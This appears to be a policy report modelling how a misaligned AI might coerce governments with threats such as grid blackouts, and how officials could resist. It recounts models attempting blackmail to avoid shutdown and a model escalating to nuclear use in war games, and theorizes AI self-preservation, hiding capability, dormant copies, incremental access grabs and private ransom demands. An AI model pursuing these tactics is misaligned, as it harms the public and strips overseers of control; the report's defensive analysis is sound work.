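| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It usually showed restraint without one, even while losing, but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. Near the end of one game, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. It still never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, the highest level of escalation. Two of its games ended that way only because the simulation's random accidents escalated the actions it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

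Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not be the whole cause. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the models faced annihilation or the overthrow of their government. High stakes could have had the same effect without a deadline.

GPT-5.2's past restraint misled its opponents. In two games, just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack, Gemini noted that it often didn't follow through on its warnings and predicted that it would hold back again. Claude made a similar mistake when it was close to winning. Claude was also hard to predict. It did what it announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time in the middle range.

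This is a reason to be careful with an AI's good record. Operators who have run a system for months without an outage have learned how it behaves when it has time to wait. Setting a shutdown date gives it a deadline, and its earlier restraint may then be a poor guide to p. The same applies to a promise an AI kept when little was at stake.

### What the systems asked for

These cases do not show whether models prefer deterrent or compellent demands, because the situation usually determined what they could demand. In the blackmail study, the executive had already scheduled the wipe, so a model trying to survive had to get him to cancel it. If he had only been considering a wipe, the same model might have told him not to order one. The scenario also gave the model no particular reason to demand more compute.

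Both maintainers faced a demand for action because the agents needed someone to approve their code. In all three cases, the system pressed for the removal of whatever was blocking its goal. This suggests looking first at what is blocking an AI, but three cases are too few to support a general rule, especially since researchers invented one of them.

A better experiment would give a model the same leverage in several versions of one scenario. In some, people would be considering a shutdown, and in others they would have ordered it or begun it. The model would also have something to gain, such as extra compute, and honest alternatives such as making a request or doing nothing. Researchers could count how often it made each demand and how often it made none. To learn whether the threats worked, they would need to test them on people who had something to lose by refusing.

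None of the systems had control of infrastructure that it could use to bargain. The blackmailing models had a secret about one man, and nobody can take back a secret the way engineers can take back access to a power grid. In RAND's exercise, the agents attacked infrastructure but demanded nothing. Nobody has tested whether or how a model would use a blackout to bargain.

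## Which demands a misaligned AI would be likely to make

A misaligned AI that could black out a region would probably make few open demands. The most likely is a demand to be left running, probably made when people were already close to shutting it down. If the AI wanted compute, it would often do better to take it or quietly approach one company, and it would rarely have a good reason to publicly demand a law. These are inferences from theory and invented numbers. Researchers who write about rogue AI have mostly asked whether it would fight people, trade with them or hide from them, and have seldom asked what it would demand.

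*Consider granting AIs freedom* comes closer than most sources to describing what a misaligned AI might demand. It suggests that misaligned agents might try to escape to computers outside their data center, or persuade people to give them more freedom. That could mean permission for one particular action, or broad legal rights to own property, sign contracts and bring claims in court. The essay's list includes these requests for freedom but no threats.

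### Five demands compared

The table applies the compliance condition to five demands, each backed by the threat of a blackout that would cost $10 billion. Amounts are in billions of dollars. All the values are invented, and those for compute come from the earlier example in which more compute let the AI threaten a second region.

| Demand | C | F | p | r | C + F | (p − r)H | Decision | Smallest H that works |
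|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not shut me down | 1.0 | 1.0 | 60% | 10% | 2.0 | 5.0 | Comply | 4.0 |
| Leave my unauthorized copies running | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% | 15% | 2.5 | 3.5 | Comply | 7.1 |
| Halt the shutdown in progress | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 15% | 3.0 | 3.5 | Comply | 8.6 |
| Grant me compute | 1.0 | 3.0 | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 3.0 | Refuse | 13.3 |
| Pass a law protecting me | 2.0 | 1.0 | 40% | 25% | 3.0 | 1.5 | Refuse | 20.0 |

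The threat is most believable when the AI would otherwise lose everything, so p is highest for the demand not to be shut down. The demand for a law has the highest r because legislators may pass the law too late or in a form that the AI rejects. The unauthorized copies are a small burden on their hosts now, but they may multiply, which raises F. Halting a shutdown that has already begun is a visible retreat, which raises C, and the AI has by then lost some of its capacity, which lowers p.

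The last column shows how harmful the threatened blackout must be before the government complies. The AI would have to threaten five times as much harm to get a law passed as it would to be left running. A challenger that has to start the harm itself usually can't make such a large threat believable.

Different assumptions can reverse the order. In each row below, the other values stay as they were.

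| Demand | New assumption | C + F | (p − r)H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not shut me down | Removing the AI later may cost far more (F = 4.5) | 5.5 | 5.0 | Refuse |
| Do not shut me down | Operators can switch the AI off in seconds (p = 15%) | 2.0 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Grant me compute | A company lends servers it can take back, and engineers expect to secure the grid within weeks (F = 0.5) | 1.5 | 3.0 | Comply |
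| Give me legal cover | One company signs a contract, and no legislature has to vote (C = 0.5, r = 15%) | 1.5 | 2.5 | Comply |

If officials expect the AI to become much harder to remove, and a company can safely lend it servers, they will refuse to leave the AI running indefinitely but agree to lend it the servers for a few weeks. They treat the two demands differently because of how long each concession lasts. A temporary loan gives engineers time to work, whereas an indefinite promise not to shut the AI down gives both sides time, and the AI may make better use of it.

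The higher F in the first row assumes a 35 percent chance that removing the AI later will cost $10 billion more than removing it now. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how costs could rise this way. The mildest responses to a hostile AI include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. A more serious incident might require cutting networks and denying the AI computing infrastructure. In the worst cases, authorities would shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. An AI that people could isolate this month might later spread until only a network shutdown would stop it.

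### The case for demanding to be left alone

The AI's strongest reason to prefer a deterrent demand is that even a divided government complies by default. Such a demand is also clear, needs no deadline and is easy to obey without embarrassment.

Survival is also useful to an AI with almost any goal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares an AI that accepts a constant risk of shutdown with one that ends the risk by taking control from people. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period and values a unit in the next period at 99 percent of a unit now. If it faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, it can expect a total of about 50 units. If it removes that risk, it can expect 99 units, minus whatever it loses in the confrontation. It therefore gains by confronting people unless it would lose more than about 49 units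 by doing so.

This result depends heavily on how much the AI cares about the future. If it values the next period at only 90 percent of the present one, the same formulas give it about 9 units whether it confronts people or not, so it has no reason to confront them. Saklakov also assumes that a confrontation always succeeds and ends the risk for good, but a threat to a power grid is much less reliable.

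A far-sighted AI facing a small but permanent risk of shutdown would gain a lot by making people give up the option of shutting it down. It would have no similar need for more compute if its current machines were enough for its goals.

### Why it might keep quiet instead

Before an AI demands that people not shut it down, it has to consider how likely they are to do so anyway. Suppose it expects a 30 percent chance that officials will defy its threat and shut it down. It does better to keep quiet if it sees only a 5 percent chance of shutdown without the threat, but it does better to make the threat if the government has already ordered a shutdown and that chance is 90 percent.

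A purely deterrent demand is therefore most likely to succeed when the AI has least reason to make it. By the time the AI has good reason to make a demand, officials may have set a date or begun turning off machines, and complying would require them to act. In the first table, this is a shift from the demand that works most easily to one that barely works.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect silence. In one of the paper's models, people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognized it. All such AIs, aligned or not, hide their capability as long as they are fairly rare and lose less by hiding than they expect to gain from continuing. Threatening the grid would undo this concealment, because the threat works only if people believe the AI can carry it out.

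Making the threat may also cause the shutdown. Saklakov finds that when an AI would lose nothing by confronting people, and both sides know this, there is no stable peace, because people who expect a confrontation will try to act first. Officials who had thought of the AI as a faulty product would learn from the threat that it had access to the grid and was willing to use that access.

#### Holding the threat for years

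An AI that wants to survive indefinitely has to maintain its threat indefinitely, while engineers work to remove its access. Suppose engineers have a 10 percent chance each week of removing the access, as in the earlier example of a proven threat, and officials shut the AI down once the access is gone. By Saklakov's formula, with each period set to a week, the AI can expect a total of only about 9 units, compared with the 50 it could expect by keeping quiet and accepting a 1 percent weekly risk.

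Under these assumptions, the threat helps the AI only if its weekly chance of losing access after making the threat is lower than its weekly chance of being shut down if it stays silent. This is easily true when a shutdown is scheduled for tonight, but not when the AI only has a vague worry that people might want to replace it someday.

The AI might hold out longer by leaving dormant copies of itself behind. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI could install such copies on many devices and start again once people relax their precautions, so people have to find the copies before lifting the containment. A surviving copy could threaten a power grid only if the AI also kept or regained access to the grid.

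Threatening a blackout may also become less effective as the AI becomes more alarming. A government prepared to cut the region's power to contain the AI, as in Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response, would be unlikely to give in to avoid the same blackout. The threat would then matter only if the AI could cause more damage than officials had already decided to accept.

#### Survival may not be enough

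Operators could obey "do not shut me down" by leaving the AI running on one server with no network connection and nothing to do. The AI would probably not be satisfied with that. If it then demanded a connection, it would be asking people to act rather than to refrain from shutting it down.

How likely a misaligned AI is to want more than it already has depends on its goals. Mohseni distinguishes satiable goals, which an AI can achieve with limited resources, from insatiable ones, for which more resources always help. An AI with a satiable goal might already have what it needs and want only to be left alone. An AI with an insatiable goal would keep finding uses for more chips and electricity, so protecting what it already has would not be enough. Mohseni treats insatiable goals as a premise that could be false, and nobody knows which kind a particular misaligned system would have.

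An AI with a deadline for its own task would also gain less from surviving indefinitely. If it must finish a calculation by the end of the month, being left running on too few machines is almost as bad as being shut down. In the UK government's test with the software maintainer, the agent pressed for the approval its task seemed to require, not for its own survival.

A law against turning an AI off may be less useful to the AI than it seems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that conflicting goals would put people and human-level AIs into strategic competition that could become violent. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, a simple right not to be turned off would not solve this. Any security the right gave the AI would reduce people's control, so the AI would expect them to discard the right when it became inconvenient. In this report's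 terms, legislators could not give the AI a credible assurance.

Mohseni explains that Salib and Goldstein instead favor rights to make contracts and own property, because both sides can gain from repeated trade. An AI that followed this reasoning might ask for a bank account before immunity from shutdown. Officials would find a bank account easier to grant, so C would be lower. But F could be higher, because an AI with contract and property rights can rent its own servers.

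### Ways to avoid compelling anyone

An AI that wants more than survival can try to bring about what it wants first and then demand only that people not undo it, or it can make a demand so small or attractive that people give in easily. How well either approach would work for an AI must again be inferred, mostly from what states and criminals have done.

#### Taking first

By Altman's count, states have gained territory far more often by seizing it than by demanding it. An AI could likewise run copies of itself on other people's machines and threaten a blackout only if the owners tried to remove them.

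The AI would have to choose between hiding copies of itself and protecting them with a threat, because people can't obey a demand to leave the copies alone if they don't know about them. An owner might destroy a hidden copy by accident while wiping a server during routine maintenance, and the AI would gain nothing by punishing that. To deter deliberate removal, it would have to reveal that the copies existed, and then every owner who had noticed something odd would know what to look for.

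Before any threat, the signs of a misaligned AI would be things like computing bills that nobody can explain or the same unfamiliar program on machines with unrelated owners. A single deterrent message would also reveal something, because an AI that warns people not to touch certain servers shows them which ones matter to it.

An AI can take only what it can reach, so it can seize processing time but would find it hard to seize a new data center or a steady supply of chips. Stolen capacity is also spread among many owners, some of whom may clean their machines despite the AI's threats, particularly if the threatened blackout would hit another region.

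The danger grows if the AI no longer needs the owners. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect once a rogue AI can replicate and secure its own compute or energy. That possibility belongs in F when officials decide whether to tolerate the copies.

#### Advancing in small steps

Schelling credits "salami tactics" to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little. Each step differs too little from the last to justify a confrontation, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

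Schelling notes that states probe each other's commitments through small intrusions, claiming that an intrusion was accidental if they meet resistance and treating it as a precedent if they don't. An AI could test limits on its access the same way. It might keep a backup that nobody approved, then run it occasionally, then leave it on. If somebody objected, it could call the latest step a mistake and reverse it.

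People are more likely to notice an AI gradually gaining access if they compare its current access with what they approved at the start rather than with what it had last week. Accidental errors should sometimes leave an AI with less access than it is supposed to have, so a long run of errors that all give it more is suspicious.

Small steps take time, which the AI may not have if engineers are closing in on it. They also depend on people reacting predictably. Schelling suggests that a state unable to enforce every detail of a commitment can still benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. If operators sometimes shut down a whole system over a minor violation, an AI cannot assume that they will tolerate its next small step. The Soviet Union misjudged what would be tolerated in Cuba, where it had increased its military presence for some time before the missiles provoked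 a crisis.

#### Asking one person or company

A private demand can succeed with a weak threat because whoever gives in bears only part of the loss that follows. Suppose an AI threatens a cloud company with an outage that would cost it $50 million, and asks for servers worth $500,000. If giving in lowers the chance of the outage by only 5 percentage points, doing so is worth $2.5 million to the company, so it has an obvious reason to agree. If the servers later help the AI threaten a second region, most of the resulting loss falls on other people.

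Such a demand already resembles a ransom, and the AI might even ask for money. Demanding a particular kind of chip, or access to a particular laboratory, could reveal what it is trying to do. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses how people who want to make a deal with such an AI might convert all their offers into money, so that it can bargain without revealing its goals. An AI making threats could ask for money for the same reason, then buy what it needed from suppliers who knew nothing about the threat.

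Colleagues might notice an unexplained exception to access rules, a contract with no clear business purpose, or a manager who insists on approving something alone. None of these is proof, since companies also do these things for ordinary reasons.

The main limit on what the AI could get from one person is what that person controls. A large block of compute usually needs several approvals, and a law needs many more. The AI could approach more people, but each might report it. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of doing so, approaching ten people would give the AI an 89 percent chance of being exposed.

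#### Adding an offer to the threat

In the first table, the government refuses to grant compute because complying would cost $4 billion and be worth only $3 billion. If the AI also offered something worth more than $1 billion, such as a much cheaper way to run the grid, the government would agree. An offer also lets officials describe the deal as a purchase, which is a more dignified explanation.

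*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) warns that some of the abilities that help AI systems cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. An AI that understands what people want and can make believable commitments is better at striking fair bargains, but also at designing threats that people will find it convenient to give in to.

The same act can be both an offer and a threat. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against American wishes and said they would resist any attempt to move them. President Harry Truman told General Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew. France depended on the supplies and gave way. Schelling describes this as pressure too mild to provoke a fight.

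An AI that already worked for a utility could apply similar pressure by stopping work. Goldstein suggests that AI systems might first learn to act together through strikes at companies that employ them. If a utility had dismissed the staff who once did the AI's job, a strike might be nearly as damaging as an attack, without the AI breaking into anything. The warning sign would be growing dependence on one system for work that nobody else could quickly take over.

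To find out how much a deal depends on the threat, officials could ask for the same exchange after engineers have secured the grid. An AI making an honest offer should still be interested, though perhaps on different terms. If the offer is valid only while inspections stop, the deal probably depends mostly on the threat.

An offer from a misaligned AI has to be worth something and safe to accept. Engineers would need to check any software or design from the AI before using it, which takes time and makes the offer less valuable. The AI also has to trust people to keep their side of the bargain. *Making deals with early schemers*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that an AI would be unsure of this and would therefore want more generous terms. This doubt might also lead an AI to keep its threat in reserve, which would make people less willing to trust it.

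### Too weak to threaten, or too strong to need to

Some researchers would expect almost no threats of this kind. A weak AI would have reason to avoid them because they reveal its intentions while people can still stop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI less powerful than humans would rationally hide its goals and pretend to share human goals. If it still depended on human labor, it might covertly influence leaders and public opinion, or pay people and companies to carry out tasks.

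A weak AI might also do better by confessing. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves and help with safety work. It argues that this may be the best option for AIs without a reasonable chance of taking over, though AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse. Believable offers would give a weak AI an alternative to hiding or making threats.

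These arguments show what a sensible AI should do, but real systems may not be sensible. In Anthropic's test, models with no power beyond an email account attempted blackmail hours before a scheduled wipe. Their threats may have been unlikely to work, but a system that expects to lose everything by waiting can rationally accept poor odds. Weakness therefore makes early threats unlikely, but it does less to rule out a desperate threat just before shutdown, including one the AI could not carry out.

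A very strong AI might take what it wants instead of demanding it. The agents in RAND's exercise seized factories and made no demands. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein leave the most capable AIs out of their argument for trade, because such AIs might not need anything from humans or risk anything by attacking them.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI would not take without limit, even if it were greedy and stronger than humans. The paper examines when such an AI would trade and when it would steal. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, an AI that takes too much drives them away and loses future income. Even if they can't leave, it takes only part of what they produce. People can also make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough to live on.

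In that world, people are making the threats, and the AI has reason to make a standing demand much like a tax. But this argument holds only if the AI still wants what people produce. In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people will leave them at most a share of resources equal to the fraction of its output that depends on them plus the fraction they could destroy in a conflict. If people contribute 30 percent and could destroy 5 percent, they might keep up to 35 percent. If both fractions fall to zero, the AI has no reason to leave them anything.

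Mohseni assumes that AI systems will become more independent as they become more capable. If they do, the demands should disappear at different times. An AI with its own chip factories would stop asking for compute, and one that courts and police could not act against would not need a law to protect it. An AI might keep demanding that people not attack it for as long as they could seriously damage it.

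## How those threatened can change the AI's options

People who might receive such a threat can prepare by reducing the harm it could do, convincing the AI that it won't gain from making demands, or giving the AI something to lose. They can also set things up so that an AI that wants to keep running has to make someone act, rather than deter people from shutting it down.

### Permissions that expire

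People can obey "do not shut me down" by carrying on as before, unless the AI runs under a permission that expires. Suppose its cloud account closes every Friday unless an engineer renews it. The AI must then get someone to renew the account, so its demand is compellent, and if the government cannot agree on an answer, the account closes and the AI stops. Renewal has to require a person's decision, because if a script renews the account automatically, the demand is deterrent again.

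Cloud companies can already suspend accounts, a measure that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates as ready to use. But suspending accounts would not stop copies of the AI on stolen machines. Only a permission built into the chips could do that.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how such a chip could work. It would contain thousands of small security circuits, each following the same steps:

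1. The circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
3. The authorizer returns a license, signed with a secret key, that is valid only for that number.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops the part of the chip that it controls.

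Petrie made "off" the default because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Even 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

A simpler version would use firmware, the low-level software already on the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips might be able to support this within a year, although someone with physical access could defeat it. An AI working over a network lacks that access, but it could hire a person or look for a flaw in the firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that people could deliver licenses on a physical drive, so renewing them would not require a network that the AI might control.

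The designers of these schemes were mostly concerned with stolen, smuggled or misused chips. The idea of using them against coercion is an inference from the difference between the two kinds of demand.

#### Chip licensing in 2026

Expiring chip licenses are still a proposal. Ansari classes off-switches built into chips as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Developing them could take 18 months to 4 years, and they would need another 4 years to become widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that chips already in use will stay outside any such system for a long time, so an AI could run on those.

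The American bills closest to passing would not create such licenses. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Representative Bill Foster planned a bill in 2025 to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, covers only the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists it among three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for that bill.

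Representative Huizenga (2026) proposed a version for the House defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Its text says that it does not direct the government to require a kill switch or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. An AI in an American data center could therefore keep running without anyone's renewed permission.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November Lieu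 wanted Congress to pass the bill before its session ended. A faster shutdown could lower p by leaving the AI less time to cause a blackout. But somebody would still have to use the switch, so "do not shut me down" would remain a deterrent demand.

#### How expiring permissions can fail

A licensing system for chips gives an AI something new to attack. Petrie warns that a thief with the signing keys could issue unlimited licenses, and that someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. An AI able to destroy the keys could threaten hospitals and banks that use the same chips. Petrie's remedies include storing backup keys in several places and issuing licenses that last for days, which gives people time to repair a broken connection.

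*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key has the real authority over the chips. An AI would then have good reason to threaten that person in private. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys, which would also make a private threat less useful. Agreement between countries would be harder to reach, because many governments would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their computers.

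Each expiry date is also a deadline for the AI, and GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in Payne's war games when it had one.

Slowing the AI down might provoke it less than stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated chips that restrict access to memory, which cut performance by up to 80 percent. They prefer this to a full shutdown, which also stops harmless work on the same chip. A slowed AI still has something to lose by causing a blackout, but it may still be able to cause one.

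### Manual operation, isolation and backups

A utility that can run its equipment by hand lowers H, because it can end a blackout sooner. Disconnecting control systems from outside networks lowers p. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and three other federal agencies advised operators of industrial equipment to take it off the public internet, separate it from office networks and practice running it manually. They also recommended regularly testing backups, standby systems and "islanding," which means running part of a system while it is cut off from the rest. American reliability standards require grid operators to plan how to restart after a complete shutdown, using generators that need no outside power.

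The example below combines backups with expiring permissions, starting from the values for "do not shut me down" in the earlier comparison of five demands. Backups halve blackout damage to $5 billion. Expiring permissions force officials to renew in public, which raises C by $500 million. They also create a 30 percent chance that a renewal comes late and the AI treats it as a refusal, so r rises from 10 to 25 percent. Amounts in the example are in billions of dollars.

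| Preparation | C + F | (p − r)H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.0 | Comply |
| Backups only | 2.0 | 2.5 | Comply |
| Expiring permissions only | 2.5 | 3.5 | Comply |
| Both | 2.5 | 1.75 | Refuse |

Neither measure is enough by itself with these numbers, but the two together are.

Manual operation needs more staff, regular drills and spare equipment, and crews usually cannot run a whole grid by hand as well as computers can. Restoring software from backups fails if the AI has altered them or if the restored software still has the flaw that let the AI in. Backup power can also keep the AI's own data center running, so utilities and governments should decide in advance which sites they would leave without power.

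An AI that sees engineers closing off its access may use that access while it still can, so utilities should close it off as routine maintenance, before any dispute. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control over significant resources before anyone notices. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that developers train AI systems on the methods people use to detect malicious behavior, and compares this to giving an adversary one's war plans. A utility could at least keep its detailed restoration plans on paper.

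### Refusing in advance

A government could announce that it will never provide compute or legal cover in response to a threat. An AI that believed this would gain nothing by demanding them. Bans on ransom payments rest on the same idea. The announcement is easy to make, but if an AI makes a threat anyway, the government may have to accept damage to keep its word.

If the AI makes the threat anyway, the government may still be better off complying. In the first $10 billion example, complying was $500 million cheaper than refusing. The announcement would change that decision only if breaking it cost the government more than $500 million in lost reputation. An AI that could estimate that loss might ignore the announcement.

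A refusal is more believable when giving in is difficult. If several people in different agencies must approve any transfer of compute, a frightened official cannot hand it over alone. A narrow promise is also more believable than a broad one, because a government that has sworn never to negotiate will probably want an exception. But strict rules can also block useful concessions, such as lending servers for two weeks while engineers secure the grid.

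Refusing can also give an AI a reason to carry out its threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible, but that the effect on the threatener's reputation would probably be bad in most cases. An AI that planned to threaten many regions might accept a loss in the first one to frighten the others.

### Giving in some of the time

Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI safety, has proposed that a target give in to threats at random, instead of always refusing or always giving in. The probability of giving in would be just low enough that the threatener doesn't expect to gain from making the threat. The idea comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

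Samin explains it with an ultimatum game over $10, in which the responder considers $5 fair. If the proposer offers $4, the responder accepts slightly less than five times out of six. The proposer keeps $6 when the responder accepts, so it averages slightly less than the $5 it would have kept by making a fair offer. The responder still gets $4 most of the time.

The same method works for the grid, here with invented values. Suppose the AI values the compute it demands at 10 points. If officials refuse and it causes a blackout, people hunt it down and it loses 10 points. If it makes no threat, it can earn 2 points from a small paid contract. When officials give in 60 percent of the time, the AI expects 2 points from a threat (60 percent of 10, minus 40 percent of 10), the same as it would get without one. So officials announce that they will give in 59 percent of the time. The AI now does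 slightly better by not threatening. If it threatens anyway, the region has a 59 percent chance of avoiding the blackout, compared with no chance if officials always refused.

This proposal depends on knowing what the AI stands to gain and lose. If the AI loses only 2 points from a failed threat instead of 10, it gains about 5 points by making a threat under the same policy. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to simply refuse. Officials facing an unfamiliar AI would know almost as little, so in practice the proposal may amount to refusal.

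Critics also point out that an AI could adopt its own fixed policy of carrying out every threat, whatever people have announced, and leave them to adapt. The proposal doesn't explain why the AI should be the one to adjust. The AI would also have to understand people's policy. A faulty system that repeats a threat mechanically wouldn't respond to that policy, so the sensible choice would be to get out of the way, as a driver would for a rolling boulder.

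It would also be politically difficult for an official to let a random number decide whether a region loses power. If the result was to refuse, the public would demand that the government comply anyway, and an AI that foresaw this would expect to win nearly every time.

Still, the example suggests that increasing the rewards for cooperation could also discourage threats. If cooperating earned the AI 6 points instead of 2, officials could give in almost 80 percent of the time without making threats worthwhile.

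### Promises to the AI

An AI that expects people to delete it whatever it does has little reason to hold back. Suppose it thinks it has a 95 percent chance of deletion if it causes a blackout and a 90 percent chance if it doesn't. Causing one then adds only five percentage points to its risk. If people could convince it that holding back would lower the chance to 20 percent, it would have much more to lose, and p would fall. This is the assurance dilemma again, except that here people need the AI to believe them.

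Those threatened can inexpensively promise to store an AI instead of deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It did so partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. But storage would offer little to an AI trying to finish a task this month, and someone could steal the stored copy.

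*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers find out what an AI wants and promise to provide whatever they easily can. Its example is an AI called Alex that cares about its reward, the score it receives in training. Alex would not give up a guaranteed reward for any plan with more than a 1 percent chance of leaving it with none. Once developers guarantee the reward, trying to seize control is no longer worth the risk to Alex. This would not work on an AI with insatiable goals, because no small offer would be enough.

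An AI might have good reason to doubt such promises. It cannot take people to court, and researchers often invent situations to test it, as Anthropic did with the executive and the five o'clock wipe. Developers could publish their promises before any dispute, keep them in small matters first, and reserve specific wording for genuine offers, never using it in tests. They would also need to offer at least as much to an AI that makes no threats, so that the promise does not reward threatening people.

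*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* expects a rogue AI to ignore threats of punishment, and such an AI might ignore promises too. The paper recommends closer monitoring, including studying rogue AI on a machine cut off from all networks, and setting up teams with resources in advance. Nobody knows whether a real rogue AI would respond to incentives. Backups and manual operation would limit the damage either way, which is a good reason to pay for them first.

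### Questions for an official who has just received a threat

The first questions are urgent and don't depend on understanding the AI.

1. Can crews keep hospitals, water and emergency communications working if the power fails tonight? They should start preparing before anyone answers the message, and talk over channels that the AI cannot read.
2. Who sent the threat, and can they carry it out? A person may be using the AI, or only pretending to be one.
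3. Would doing nothing satisfy the demand? Check for scheduled shutdowns and permissions that are about to expire, because either could turn a demand to refrain into a demand to act.
4. Has anyone else received a demand? An executive or engineer may already be dealing with the AI in private.
5. How likely is the harm if people refuse, and how likely is it if they comply? If the two answers are close, a concession buys almost nothing.
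6. What could the AI do with the concession, and could people take it back?
7. What can engineers repair, disconnect or restore before the deadline?
8. What can the government truthfully promise if the AI holds back, and who has the authority to keep that promise?
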